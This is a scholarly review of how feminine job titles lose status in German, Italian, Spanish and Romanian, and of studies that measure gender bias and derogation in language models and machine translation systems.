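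Levshina and colleagues' study does not really contradict Schnell and Xu's English result, because the two differ in scope and method. Schnell and Xu followed a hundred word pairs over two centuries and measured which words occur nearby, whereas Levshina and colleagues examined seven pairs over a few decades and measured attitudes towards the people described. The Levshina study does count against the simplest version of Schulz's explanation, that a general dislike of women is still making words for them more negative.

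### Why sentiment can miss a loss of status

Both studies measure how favourable the language around a word is, not the rank of the person it names. If a novel described its governesses as kind, clever and devoted, "governess" would score well on sentiment even though a governess is an employee in someone else's house.

Research on stereotypes shows the same separation. Levshina and colleagues describe a 1990 study of 30 countries in which participants matched 300 adjectives with men or women. The stereotype of women was more favourable than that of men in some countries, including Italy and France, and less favourable in others, including Japan and Nigeria. But in every country, men were stereotyped as stronger and more active than women. A measure of favourability alone would miss this difference.

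Historical dictionaries can record rank and approval separately. *Höflichkeit von Personenbezeichnungen in historischen Wörterbüchern und die Pejorisierung von Frauenbezeichnungen* (Sökefeld, 2023) examines 30 German words for people in five dictionaries from 1556 to 1801. It notes whether each entry explicitly gives the word a high or low rank or a favourable or unfavourable judgement. The latest dictionary, by Johann Christoph Adelung, has the fullest entries.

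| What Adelung recorded about the word | Words for women | Words for men |
|---|---|---|
| High status | Dame, Frau, Frauenzimmer, Fräulein | Herr, Junker |
| Low status | Frau, Frauenbild, Jungfer, Jungfrau, Weib, Weibsperson | Kerl, Knecht, Mann |
| Favourable judgement | Frau, Fräulein, Jungfer, Jungfrau, Matrone | Herr, Mann |
| Unfavourable judgement | Weib | Bube, Bursche, Junge, Junker, Kerl, Knecht, Mann |

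Twice as many of the women's words as of the men's could refer to someone of low rank in German. Anyone who counted only favourable and unfavourable judgements would miss this and conclude that women's words had fared better than men's. "Jungfrau" and "Jungfer", words for an unmarried woman, appear under both low status and favourable judgement because speakers used them as polite titles for women of humble birth.

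The table understates the unfavourable meanings of words for women. Sökefeld recorded sexual meanings under a separate heading and has not yet analysed them, so words such as "Dirne", which came to mean a prostitute, are missing from it. Most words in the table name people by sex, age or rank, not by occupation.

### Politeness or contempt

In German, "Frau" once meant a noblewoman and now means any woman, while "Weib", once the neutral word for a woman, is now an insult. The linguist Rudi Keller argued that both words lost status because speakers were trying to be polite to women. In his account, speakers at court preferred to address a woman with a title slightly too grand than with one slightly too modest. As more women were called "Frau", it became the ordinary word, and "Weib" came to sound rude.

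Damaris Nübling objected that politeness can reduce a word's high rank but cannot explain how a word acquires a new, negative meaning. She distinguished words that lost social rank, such as "Frau", from words that came to mean a servant, such as "Magd" (maid), and words that acquired a sexual meaning, such as "Dirne". She pointed out that speakers were polite to men too, and saw the decline of women's words as reflecting women's low position in society.

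Sökefeld found examples of Keller's process in Adelung's dictionary. According to Adelung, "Jungfrau" was once a title for unmarried women of the highest rank. Princesses then took the title "Fräulein", which later spread to the lower nobility. By Adelung's time, "Jungfrau" was a polite title for the humblest townswomen, and women of better standing preferred the French "Mademoiselle". The men's title "Herr" also fell from a word for nobles to a polite address for strangers, and kings and emperors stopped using it. Politeness therefore explains some of the loss of rank in both men's and women's titles.

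The dictionaries' 882 example phrases offer some support for Nübling. All five disparaging remarks about an entire sex were about women, including a saying that nature weeps when a woman is born. The only favourable remark about an entire sex was about men. Individual men received more negative descriptions than individual women (33 against 15), but 25 of the 33 appeared under "Bube", which can mean a boy or a scoundrel. Most of the differences between the sexes were not statistically significant, but praise referred to looks significantly more often for women (14 of 44 cases) than for men (4 of 46).

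Sökefeld concludes that politeness and prejudice both contributed. Prejudice therefore explains less than Schulz thought, since a word for women can lose rank without anyone intending an insult. But politeness alone could explain only why German titles lost rank, not why some of the words became sexual.

### Experiments on the title "avvocata"

Experiments can show how people react to a feminine job title today, which historical evidence cannot. Researchers describe the same woman with either the masculine or the feminine title and ask readers to rate her. Italian is well suited to this because women lawyers use both the masculine "avvocato" and the feminine "avvocata". In the province of Trento, about 15% of women lawyers use the feminine.

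Burlacu, Cappelletti and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of a Vowel*, recruited 227 professionals there, including lawyers, accountants and architects. Each read about legal problems and rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they would be to contact each of four lawyers, two men and two women. The lawyers' profiles gave details such as age, experience and membership of a law firm. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw every woman described as "avvocata", and the rest saw "avvocato".

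| Legal problem | Women's lead over men with "avvocato" | Change in that lead with "avvocata" | Women's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds together | 0.70 | −0.36 | about 0.3 |
| Family law | 0.98 | −0.54 | about 0.4 |
| Criminal or commercial law | 0.41 | −0.19 | about 0.2 |

The feminine title lowered women's scores by 0.36 points relative to men's. This roughly halved women's advantage, but readers still rated them above men in both conditions. Women's own scores fell by only about 0.2 points, and the rest of the change came from slightly higher scores for men.

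The overall effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). It was significant in family law but not in criminal and commercial law. Burlacu and colleagues had instead expected a larger penalty in the fields associated with men. The penalty was about as large as the benefit of eight more years of experience. It was greatest for women with little experience and disappeared for those qualified to appear before Italy's highest court.

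Women penalised "avvocata" more than men did, which fits badly with the idea that the penalty simply expresses men's contempt for women. Most women in the profession use "avvocato", so a woman who chooses "avvocata" may seem to be breaking a norm or making a political statement. Readers would then be reacting to her choice of title rather than to a lower meaning in the word. Burlacu and colleagues favour discrimination as the explanation but acknowledge that their design cannot separate the possible causes.

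### Lower salaries without lower status

*Does Gender-Fair Language Pay Off?* (Horvath, Merkel and colleagues, 2016) found a different pattern in an experiment that asked 391 Austrian and Italian participants about whole professions rather than individual women. Some participants saw a masculine plural, such as the German "Schneider" (tailors), and others saw both the feminine and masculine forms, "Schneiderinnen und Schneider". Both groups estimated the profession's salary and rated its social status and its members' competence.

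For jobs associated with women, such as hairdressing and interpreting, participants who saw both forms estimated lower salaries. Averaging the published results across participant groups gives a difference of about 3.7% of the national average wage. The wording did not significantly affect salary estimates for jobs associated with men, such as engineering and truck driving.

The wording had no effect on perceived competence. It did not significantly lower the status of men's or women's jobs, although the status gap between them was wider when participants saw both forms.

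These results are weak evidence of derogation. No participant saw the feminine form alone, and the double form also affects beliefs about how many women do a job. People may have estimated a lower salary because they pictured more women and know that women tend to earn less, without attaching a lower meaning to "Schneiderin". The results also do not directly conflict with the lower ratings for "avvocata". A person can consider hairdressers as competent as before, expect them to earn less, and still hesitate to contact a lawyer who has an unusual title.

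### What people choose when they translate

If feminine titles have drawbacks, translators may avoid them even when they know the person is a woman. In *Feminine role nouns*, Dragomir (2026) asked 19 Romanian master's students of English to translate short passages such as "Nadia Bergman is a reporter. She's working on an important investigation at the moment." Romanian normally has both a masculine and a feminine form for words like "reporter".

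| English noun | Romanian translations using the masculine for a woman |
|---|---|
| minister | 89% |
| vet | 89% |
| president | 68% |
| lawyer | 53% |
| politician | 42% |
| nurse, secretary, swimmer | 0% |

The person's gender was always clear, so these choices were not guesses. Many of them would count as errors on WinoMT if a machine had made them. Another 41 participants gave similar answers when they chose between the two forms in Romanian sentences, so the lack of gender in the English nouns was not the main reason for these choices.

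Dragomir concludes that Romanian speakers keep the masculine for prestigious jobs. That is plausible, but the study did not measure prestige, and ministers and presidents are also stereotypically male. The contrast between "vet" and "swimmer" is more informative. Neither is strongly associated with men or women, so stereotypes alone cannot explain why "vet" was nearly always masculine and "swimmer" never was.

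Romanian speakers often hear the feminine endings "-easă" and "-iță" as colloquial or pejorative, and "generăleasă" has traditionally meant a general's wife. A translator could reasonably avoid such a word for a woman who commands troops. But Dragomir did not ask participants why they chose a form or how they regarded women with each title, so the study is evidence only about usage.

### Whether unfamiliarity explains the penalty

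People may think less of a feminine title simply because they rarely hear it. The best evidence comes from a comparison, described by Horvath and colleagues, in which Polish and German speakers read about social initiatives proposed by women. Polish speakers, for whom feminine titles were relatively new, supported an initiative less when its proponent had a feminine title. German speakers, who were used to feminine titles, tended to support it less when she had a masculine one. Swedish speakers also became less negative about the new gender-neutral pronoun "hen" as they grew used to it.

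Unfamiliarity does not explain all the Italian evidence. A 2012 study by Merkel, Maass and Frommelt compared the masculine "avvocato" (lawyer) with two feminine forms, the traditional "avvocatessa" and the modern "avvocata". Participants rated a woman's status lower only when she was called an "avvocatessa", although they considered "avvocata" ungrammatical. If unfamiliarity were the cause, "avvocata" should have been rated lower. The ending "-essa" itself seems to convey lower status, which is much closer to what Schulz described. Earlier Italian research had also found that women introduced as "professoressa", the usual feminine title for a teacher or professor, were less persuasive than women introduced with the masculine "professore".

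The 2012 result conflicts with the later Trento study, which found a penalty for "avvocata". One possible reason is that participants were asked about status in the earlier study and about whom to contact in the later one. Another is that many of the Trento participants were lawyers or worked with them, and so knew that "avvocata" was a minority choice. Unfamiliarity also does not easily explain the salary estimates, which fell in jobs associated with women, even though people hear the feminine titles of those jobs most often.

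Unfamiliarity is therefore a good explanation of the Polish results and a possible one for "avvocata", but a poor one for "-essa" and for the salary estimates. A stronger test would follow readers' reactions to one title as it became common. "Avvocata" could be slow to become common. In Trento, women early in their careers are penalized most for using the title, and younger lawyers use it slightly less than older ones. The penalty might disappear if most women lawyers adopted the title, but each of them has a reason to wait for others to adopt it first.

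## Semantic derogation in language models

The Trento experiment on "avvocata" kept the lawyers' profiles the same and changed only the women's title. Researchers can test a language model the same way, by keeping the job and the sentence constant and changing only the gendered form. The model shows semantic derogation if it attaches lower status, worse sentiment or sexual content to the feminine form. Writing "enfermera" for a nurse of unknown gender is occupational stereotyping, not semantic derogation.

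Even a gap between the two forms can have more than one cause. Changing "abogado" (lawyer) to "abogada" in Spanish normally changes the lawyer from a man to a woman, so a lower rating for "abogada" could come from a bias against women rather than from the word itself. Italian allows a stricter test, because a woman lawyer can be called either "avvocata" or "avvocato".

| Invented result from an Italian test | What it would be evidence of |
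|---|---|
| The model writes "infermiera" for a nurse of unknown gender | occupational stereotyping |
| It estimates lower salaries for nurses than for lawyers | a ranking of the jobs |
| It estimates a lower salary for a woman called "avvocata" than for a man called "avvocato" | bias against women lawyers, semantic derogation, or both |
| It estimates a lower salary for the same woman as "avvocata" than as "avvocato" | semantic derogation, unless rarity explains it |

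A model has fewer examples of an uncommon job title to learn from, so it may handle the title badly without having learned anything negative about it. The Spanish words for "nurse" can help separate rarity from derogation, because the feminine "enfermera" is probably more common than the masculine "enfermero". If rarity causes the gap between masculine and feminine titles, models should handle "enfermero" worse, whereas if derogation causes it, they should handle "enfermera" worse.

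Schulz's concept entered research on machine translation through the 2021 review by Savoldi and colleagues, who mention it as background on how people understand gendered words. They list only two ways a system can misrepresent women, under-representation and stereotyping. One of their examples of stereotyping is a system that makes teachers feminine and lecturers masculine, which belittles women through the choice of job. The review gives a reason to look for derogation in translations, but no measurements of it.

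### "Spinster" and "bachelor"

In an early study of English, *Good Secretaries, Bad Truck Drivers?*, Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi (2019) trained the language model BERT on film reviews to estimate the probability that a sentence is positive. They gave it 800 factual sentences, such as "This girl is a teacher", which combined 20 pairs of words for people with 20 jobs. Sentences about a "spinster" scored 0.404 lower than sentences about a "bachelor" with the same jobs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

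Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi call this "semantic pejoration", but "semantic derogation" is more exact because "bachelor" did not undergo the same change. The result is good evidence that the model had learned the negative connotations of one English word, "spinster". However, neither word is a job title, and this pair had the largest gap of the 20. Across all pairs, sentences about women scored only 0.040 lower on average, and this pair alone accounts for about half of that (0.404 / 20 ≈ 0.020).

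Other results from the same study do not suggest a general penalty for feminine words. When the researchers replaced the jobs with "person", as in "This woman is a person", the sentences about women scored 0.039 higher. Two simpler programs trained on the same reviews also scored sentences about women higher, by 0.035 and 0.077. The job affected the score far more than gender did. BERT's average score was 0.99 for sentences about scientists and 0.34 for those about truck drivers.

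Sentiment learned from film reviews is also an unreliable measure of a job's status. The two simpler programs rated "secretary" among the most positive jobs because critics had liked a 2002 film called "Secretary".

### Spanish job titles as word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word based on the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, and researchers usually measure the similarity by the angle between the vectors. Older software used the same vector for a word in every sentence, while current language models adjust the vector to the sentence, so findings about fixed vectors are mainly of historical interest.

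In *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) aligned Spanish and French word vectors built from Wikipedia with English ones, so that words with the same meaning should lie close together. The masculine "abogado" lay closer to "lawyer" than the feminine "abogada" did.

They measured this asymmetry with analogies. If "good" goes with "doctor", what goes with "buena"? "Buena" is the feminine of "good", so the correct answer is "doctora". With the masculine "bueno", it is "doctor". For each question they ranked the Spanish words by how well they fitted, and calculated the mean reciprocal rank:

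MRR = (1/N) × Σ (1 / rank of the correct answer)

A correct answer scores 1 if it is ranked first, 1/2 if second and 1/5 if fifth. Across 58 Spanish jobs and seven adjectives, masculine titles scored 0.69 and feminine titles 0.21. In French, masculine titles scored 0.65 and feminine titles 0.17.

The feminine titles were much further from the English word, but distance alone does not show how two words differ. "Abogada" could be further from "lawyer" because it is rarer, or because Spanish writers use "abogado" for lawyers in general, much as English writers use "lawyer". It could also be further away because it appears alongside words for junior staff, which would be derogation, but Zhou and colleagues did not test for that. Their vectors also placed "nurse" closer to "enfermera" than to "enfermero", which stereotyping or frequency explains better than derogation does.

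### How grammatical gender distorts the measurements

In Spanish, feminine articles and adjectives accompany all feminine nouns, including nouns for things, so the word vector for "abogada" (female lawyer) partly resembles the vector for "mesa" (table). This resemblance can affect any measurement that compares masculine and feminine words, even though it has nothing to do with women.

Grammatical gender can affect word vectors enough to reverse a result. *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages* (Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan, 2022) describes Polish vectors that appeared to associate science with women, the opposite of what psychologists had found in people. The Polish words chosen to represent science included feminine nouns. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (McCurdy and Serbetci, 2020) found that grammatical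 gender affected vectors much more than did the stereotype linking men with careers and women with family.

Zhou and colleagues separated the two kinds of gender with geometry. They found one direction, d, that distinguishes words such as "hombre" (man) from words such as "mujer" (woman). They found a second direction, g, that distinguishes about 3,000 masculine common nouns from about 3,000 feminine ones. They then subtracted the part of d that lies along g:

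s = d − (d · g) g

Here g has length 1, and s is the remaining direction, which represents semantic gender. Nouns for objects fell near the neutral point on s, as they should. Feminine job titles were still further from that point than masculine ones, so grammatical gender does not seem to explain the whole asymmetry.

Subtracting grammatical gender once may not be enough, however. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan trained a program to tell masculine from feminine nouns for objects, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated the process until its accuracy fell from 96% to 50%, no better than guessing. Measured social bias then rose by an average of 0.24 standard deviations across five languages. Grammatical gender had been hiding some bias as well as creating false signs of it.

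Other solutions remove the words that a test of derogation needs. McCurdy and Serbetci shrank the grammatical effect by reducing every word in the training text to its dictionary form, which can also turn "abogada" into "abogado". Biesialska, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship of Social Gender Equality and Grammatical Gender*, used a common English test that measures how strongly a model links "he" or "she" with a job. In Spanish, the test failed to separate jobs done mostly by men from jobs done mostly by women, because the job titles carry grammatical gender. They replaced the titles with phrases such as "works in the fishing sector", which solves the problem for research on stereotypes but leaves no pair of titles to compare.

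### Hurtful completions

Sexual meanings are the easiest kind of derogation to recognize, and older language models produced them readily. In *HONEST*, Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021) asked models to complete sentences such as "La mujer sueña con ser una ___" (the woman dreams of being a ___). They combined 28 words for people with 15 sentence patterns in each of six languages, and looked up the 20 most likely completions in a dictionary of hurtful words. The table gives the results for BERT and similar models.

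| Language | Words about prostitution, women | Words about prostitution, men | General insults, women | General insults, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 8.4% | 1.1% | 6.6% | 14.8% |
| Italian | 8.7% | 0.6% | 7.9% | 11.3% |
| French | 8.7% | 0.9% | 6.8% | 12.1% |
| Romanian | 8.1% | 0.2% | 4.3% | 15.5% |
| Portuguese | 3.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 4.1% |
| English | 5.5% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 6.4% |

Men received more general insults than women in every language except Portuguese. Part of that difference comes from the dictionary, which lists many insults only in the masculine. For example, it includes the Italian "buffone" (clown) but not the feminine "buffona". Sexual insults went mainly to women in all six languages.

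Rarity cannot explain this, because "mujer" is very common. English shows the same pattern, so grammatical gender is not necessary for it, though it may add to the pattern in Spanish, where "una" restricts the model to feminine nouns. According to Nozza and colleagues, all six languages have many more words for a promiscuous woman than for a promiscuous man.

These completions are best described as a stereotype about women, expressed partly through words that had already become derogatory. The sentences were about women, girls and other people identified by sex rather than by job, so the study cannot show whether the models would use the same words with a feminine job title.

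### Recent tests of gendered titles

The closest thing to a direct test of paired job titles comes from a study of recruitment software. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*, García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025) tested five models that convert job titles into vectors and rank other titles by similarity. They searched the same list of jobs with the masculine and feminine forms of 81 Spanish titles.

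For "abogado" (male lawyer), two of one model's top 20 results contained a word for an associate or assistant. For "abogada" (female lawyer), eight of the top 20 were jobs of this kind, including one with "becario" (intern). The two words name the same job and differ only in their gendered ending, so this result meets the basic criterion for derogation. Software that relied on the ranking could show more junior jobs to women than to men.

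But the researchers chose this pair because its two rankings differed the most, and they did not count junior jobs for the other 80. To compare rankings in general, they used a measure called rank-biased overlap:

RBO = (1/k) × Σ (number of titles shared by the top d of both lists / d), for d from 1 to k

Identical lists score 1, and two long lists in random order would score about 0.5. The Spanish averages ranged from 0.91 to 0.94, which shows that gender affected the order. However, a feminine title could lower the score without bringing up worse jobs.

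The main tests also searched a list that gave gendered titles in the masculine. This favours "abogado", which appears word for word in titles such as "abogado penalista" (criminal lawyer). "Ayudante" and "asistente" (both "assistant") have the same form for men and women, so they could have risen in the "abogada" results simply because they did not clash with a feminine search. That would not explain why "adjunto" (associate) and "becario" also rose, since both are masculine.

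Rarity and ambiguity seem to matter more in Italian. In *Job Unfair*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2025) had nine language models complete sentences such as "la farmacista è considerata" (the woman pharmacist is considered), and examined 4,500 Italian and English completions by hand. In Italian, the models mistook feminine titles for something abstract, such as a business, in 12.3% of cases and for a physical object in 6.7%. The figures for masculine titles were 1.9% and 3.3%.

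Casula and colleagues point out that some feminine titles are uncommon and that Italian uses similar endings for women workers and for tools. The ending "-trice", for instance, also appears in "lavatrice" (washing machine). A model that mistakes a worker for a machine misinterprets the title but does not give her a lower rank.

In the English part of the study, "he" or "she" showed the worker's gender and the job title stayed the same. Physical appearance came up in 4% of completions about women and 1% of those about men. Words about warmth and reliability were also more typical of completions about women. These stereotypes about women within a job are closer to derogation than a count of how often nurses are female, but they are not evidence about feminine titles. Some Italian results went in the opposite direction. In several instruction-tuned models, "ceo" and "scienziata" (woman scientist)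 were typical of completions about women, while "morto" (dead) was typical of those about men.

Other paired nouns give mixed results. *Probing Feminist Representations* (Muti, Bassignana and colleagues, 2025) asked four models to complete Italian sentences about feminists and activists, with the nouns in both the feminine and masculine plural. The overall tone differed only slightly between women and men feminists. When asked what people think, the Italian model Minerva described the women as "isteriche" (hysterical) in 10 of 500 completions and the men as "ridicoli" (ridiculous) in 28.

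For activists, that model's output was more negative for the masculine form. It produced "egoisti" (selfish) 288 times for the masculine "attivisti", while its two most common words for the feminine "attiviste" were "aggressive" (154 times) and "coraggiose" (brave, 145 times). The comparison is imperfect because "attivisti" can also mean a mixed group.

English stories give some evidence against a general tendency to describe women less favourably than men. When Gadhia and colleagues stated a worker's gender and kept the job constant, they found no significant difference in sentiment in the pretrained OLMo 3 model. They also measured regard, an automatic score for how favourably a text presents a person's social standing, which can be low even in a cheerful text. Women scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than men, a much smaller gap than the 2.15 between teachers and mechanics. Later training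 lowered regard for both sexes, but less for women.

A model with equal or better scores may still write about men and women differently. *More of the Same* (2025) reports that recent models write many biographies of women but use different words for them than for men. Because English job titles such as "mechanic" do not change with gender, neither study tests the added effect of a feminine title.

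Zaranis and colleagues had GPT-4o score the quality of paired translations that differed only in gender. When the preceding sentence revealed the person's gender, GPT-4o failed to give the correct form the higher score in 44% of cases, and it made 2.6 times as many of these errors for women as for men. A masculine default is enough to explain this pattern. The scores rate translations rather than the job titles themselves, so a low score for "la profesora" does not imply that the teacher is less important.

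Such tests also need feminine titles that people use. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* cites a count in which 381 of 394 Icelandic job titles were masculine, and Icelandic speakers generally use these for women too. A made-up feminine title could score badly simply because it sounds odd.

No study appears to have directly tested current language models for semantic derogation. None of these studies asked a model to rate a person's status, salary or competence under each of two paired titles, and none tested the leading models of late 2026. The Trento design would be easy to adapt by asking a model what the same woman lawyer probably earns under each title. Adding jobs where the feminine title is the usual one would help to rule out rarity as the cause of any difference.

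### Derogation in a translation

A translation can demote a woman even if the model has no negative association with feminine titles, because the languages already have unequal words for men and women. Suppose a French article describes a man and a woman who each run a fashion house, and calls him a "couturier" and her a "couturière". A system that translates these as "fashion designer" and "seamstress" uses the usual English word for each but gives the woman a different, lower-status job, even though the rest of the article would show that "seamstress" is wrong.

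Machine translation can also turn a woman's job title into a domestic role. A housekeeper is paid to work in a hotel or private house, whereas an "ama de casa" is a housewife, so translating "She is a housekeeper" as "Es ama de casa" removes the woman's occupation. To tell whether gender caused the mistake, a researcher would have to translate the same sentence with "he". If the man keeps a paid job, the error affects only the woman. If he becomes an "amo de casa" (househusband), the system has mistranslated "housekeeper" for both.

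Similarly, a reader could take a woman general for a general's wife if a Romanian translation calls her "generăleasă".

WinoMT and GRAPE would miss most of these cases because they record only the gender of a title. Detecting the demotion requires translating matched sentences about men and women and comparing both the jobs and the genders in the output.

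## Which Spanish word "teacher" becomes

A system translating "teacher" into Spanish chooses both a noun and a gender. "Maestra" and "maestro" usually imply younger pupils than "profesora" and "profesor". Counting genders and nouns separately can hide a connection between the two choices.

Suppose a system translated 100 sentences about teachers of unknown gender like this (the numbers are invented):

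| | Maestra or maestro | Profesora or profesor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Masculine | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Each gender and each noun appears 50 times, but 80% of the women are "maestras" and only 20% of the men are "maestros". None of the studies below published counts of each noun by gender, so most of their evidence is about gender alone.

### Women's share of teachers in Spain

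The share of teachers who are women falls as students get older, according to Spain's Ministry of Education in *E9.2. Profesorado por sexo y edad* (2025). The table gives the ministry's figures for 2022–23 and what two kinds of translation system would write if they followed those figures.

| Teachers | Women | 100 titles in proportion to women's share | Title if the system always picks the likelier gender |
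|---|---|---|---|
| In schools with only infant classes | 97.4% | 97 maestra, 3 maestro | maestra |
| All "maestros" (infant and primary) | 80.8% | 81 maestra, 19 maestro | maestra |
| Secondary | 62.5% | about 63 profesora, 37 profesor | profesora |
| University | 44.2% | 44 profesora, 56 profesor | profesor |

The feminine is still the better guess for a schoolteacher whose level is unspecified, because women are 72.3% of teachers in mainstream education below university. "Teacher" is therefore a useful test word, like "nurse", because a masculine default and a guess based on who does the job lead to different translations. For a university lecturer, both lead to the same translation, so "profesor" is little evidence of how the system chose it.

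### "Teacher", "kindergarten teacher" and "lecturer"

*Did you mean, “male lawyer”?*, a Privacy SOS blog post by the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, gives some early examples. Google Translate turned "Dear teacher" into "querido maestro", but "Dear Kindergarten teacher" into "querida maestra de kinder" and "dear preschool teacher" into "querida maestra de preescolar". The post is undated, but in it the branch asks Google to show users both forms. Google began doing this for single words at the end of 2018, so the examples probably come from around then or earlier.

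The noun is the same in all three translations, so only the gender changes with the age of the children. "Querido maestro" looks like a masculine default, since about four in five "maestros" in Spain are women. A default alone would also have produced "querido maestro de kinder", so the feminine there suggests stereotyping, though it is a very accurate guess by the Spanish figures. Against those figures, a system that always wrote "maestro" would have a masculine GRAPE score of +4.2, while one that always made infant teachers feminine would have a feminine score of only +0.03. Figures from Spain are only a rough guide, because "kinder" is mainly a Latin American word. Nothing in these examples suggests derogation, because "maestro" and "maestra" name the same job.

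Gonen and Webster (2020), in *Automatically Identifying Gender Issues in Machine Translation using Perturbations*, looked for similar contrasts in sentences that people had written. They collected sentences from a careers forum on Reddit and kept 4,016 that mentioned one person without revealing that person's gender. They used the language model BERT to generate ten replacements for the word describing the person, such as "nurse" for "doctor". They then put the original and altered sentences through Google Translate and flagged the pairs in which the gender changed. For Spanish, people checked the flagged pairs and picked out 100 genuine examples.

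In one of these pairs, the writer decides to become a teacher in one sentence and a lecturer in the other, and the English is otherwise identical. Google Translate produced "Decidí ser maestra" for the teacher and "Decidí ser profesor" for the lecturer. Changing the noun is reasonable, since a university lecturer is not a "maestro", but nothing in the English justifies changing the gender. "Maestra" is evidence of stereotyping, because a masculine default would have produced "maestro". "Profesor" could result from either stereotyping or a masculine default.

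Both choices match the majority in Spain, so Farkas and Németh's bias score would be zero for each. But women's share falls only from 81% to 44% between the two jobs, while the translation switches from a woman to a man. The writer is also just entering the profession. Women make up 52.0% of university teachers in their thirties, so Spanish statistics hardly justify assuming that a new lecturer is a man.

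Across the Spanish examples, "teacher" was feminine 29 times and masculine 4 times, but the selection method favours the feminine because it only includes pairs whose words differ in gender. Most words for people came out masculine, so a feminine "teacher" nearly always differed from its partner and was likely to be included. A masculine "teacher" could be included only if it was paired with one of the few feminine words, such as "nurse".

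The effect can be large. Suppose Google Translate made "teacher" feminine in only 28 of 100 pairs, and made 95% of the partner words masculine. About 27 of the 28 feminine cases would then qualify, but only about 4 of the 72 masculine ones. The result would be close to 29 to 4 even though most translations of "teacher" were masculine. The real figure could be higher or lower, and the published counts are not enough to determine it.

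Comparing languages is safer, because Gonen and Webster used the same method for each. In French, "teacher" was masculine 7 times and feminine once, despite a method that favours the feminine. Among the French pairs with no change of gender, it was masculine 337 times and never feminine. Google Translate therefore seems to have had a strong masculine default for "teacher" in French and a much weaker one in Spanish.

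### Looking up the word on its own

Users often type a single word into a translator, which gives the system no context. In *A Case Study of Natural Gender Phenomena in Translation*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and colleagues (2020) tested this in November 2019 with 107 English job titles. For many of them, Google Translate showed both a feminine and a masculine form. The feminine came first because the list was alphabetical, so the order doesn't indicate which form the system assigned a higher probability.

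Microsoft's Bing translator usually gave a single masculine form for a job title. In Spanish, it used feminine forms only for "nurse" and "makeup artist", not for "teacher", although most schoolteachers are women. This pattern is consistent with a masculine default with a few stereotyped exceptions.

For Italian, DeepL listed the feminine first for both "teacher" and "soldier", which makes stereotyping a poor explanation. For Spanish, Rescigno and colleagues mention "doctor", "secretary" and "shop assistant" as examples of feminine results, but not "teacher".

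Google offered both genders for single words, such as "maestra" and "maestro", but its sentence translations were mostly masculine. The researchers translated sentences of the form "I am a pianist", using 30 nouns that have one form for both genders in Italian. Google's Spanish translations were 66.7% masculine and 3.3% feminine, and the rest showed no gender. When the researchers added an adjective such as "famous" or "intelligent", 96.7% were masculine.

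### Hungarian sentences about teaching

Hungarian "ő tanár" means "he is a teacher" or "she is a teacher". Rózsavári (2026), in *La representación de género en la traducción automática*, uses it as the model sentence for a test of Google Translate from Hungarian into Spanish. The published lists of results include several related sentences but not the translation of this one.

| Hungarian | Meaning | Google Translate's Spanish |
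|---|---|---|
| ő tanít | he or she teaches | él enseña |
| a tanárok | the teachers | los profesores |
| óvónő | woman kindergarten teacher | ella es maestra de guardería |
| ő jógaoktató | he or she is a yoga instructor | ella es instructora de yoga |

"Él enseña" (he teaches) is the clearest sign of a masculine default. Spanish speakers can say "enseña" without a pronoun, which leaves the gender open, so the system did not need to add "él". "Los profesores" is much weaker evidence, because it is the conventional masculine generic for a mixed staff. Rózsavári would have preferred "el profesorado" (the teaching staff), following advice from Spain's Ministry of Justice.

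The Hungarian word for a kindergarten teacher ends in "nő" (woman), so the feminine translation is correct and not an example of bias. The word for a yoga instructor has no such ending, so "instructora" does suggest stereotyping. Of 50 jobs that Rózsavári considered traditionally male, 49 came out masculine. Of the 19 traditionally female jobs whose Hungarian names lack the ending "nő", 17 came out feminine.

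Some features of the Spanish suggest that Google Translate may have translated through English. It often put "un" or "una" before the job, as English requires and Spanish does not, and it called a manicurist an "artista de uñas" (nail artist). If it did go through English, it would have had to choose between "he" and "she" before writing the Spanish, and the bias might come from that step.

### "Profesora" from Basque

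Basque has no grammatical gender, but it has gendered words for schoolteachers. Murillo and colleagues give "andereño" for a woman and "maisu" for a man. A system that translates "andereño" as "maestra" is therefore keeping the gender of the source word. Only a neutral word such as "irakasle" can show which gender the system defaults to.

*Itzulpen Automatikoko Sistemen Analisia* (Salaberria, Campos and colleagues, 2021) tested 86 job titles in the Basque sentence for "That person is a ...". Google Translate and two Basque systems, Itzultzailea and Itzuli, all translated "teacher" as the feminine "profesora". The researchers interpret this as a stereotype that connects women with caring work.

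Another possible explanation is the test sentence, which becomes "Esa persona es ..." in Spanish. "Persona" is a feminine noun even when the person is a man, which could have led the systems to make the job title feminine too. Itzultzailea used the feminine for 48.8% of the jobs and the masculine for only 23.3%, which is unusual for a translation system. All three systems also used the feminine for archaeologists, biologists and historians.

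"Persona" cannot explain everything, because engineers, doctors and plumbers stayed masculine in all three systems. Perhaps it made job titles feminine unless the system strongly associated the job with men. If so, "profesora" shows that the systems had no strong masculine association for teachers, but it doesn't show that they had a feminine stereotype. The systems also seem to have given "teacher" the right gender when the sentence made it clear. In sentences beginning with "my mother" or "my father", Google Translate made 11 of the mothers' jobs masculine, but "teacher" is not among the reversed jobs for any system.

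The results were different for real texts. In *Gender bias in MT from Basque into Spanish*, Ceberio, Elejalde and colleagues (2026) translated passages from literature, news and science with Elia, the current name of Itzultzailea. Using Spanish employment data, they classed 16 jobs, including "irakasle", as stereotypically female. When the Basque sentence didn't specify gender, Elia used the masculine for 76% of the mentions of these jobs and the feminine for 17%. For stereotypically male jobs, the figures were 94% and 1%.

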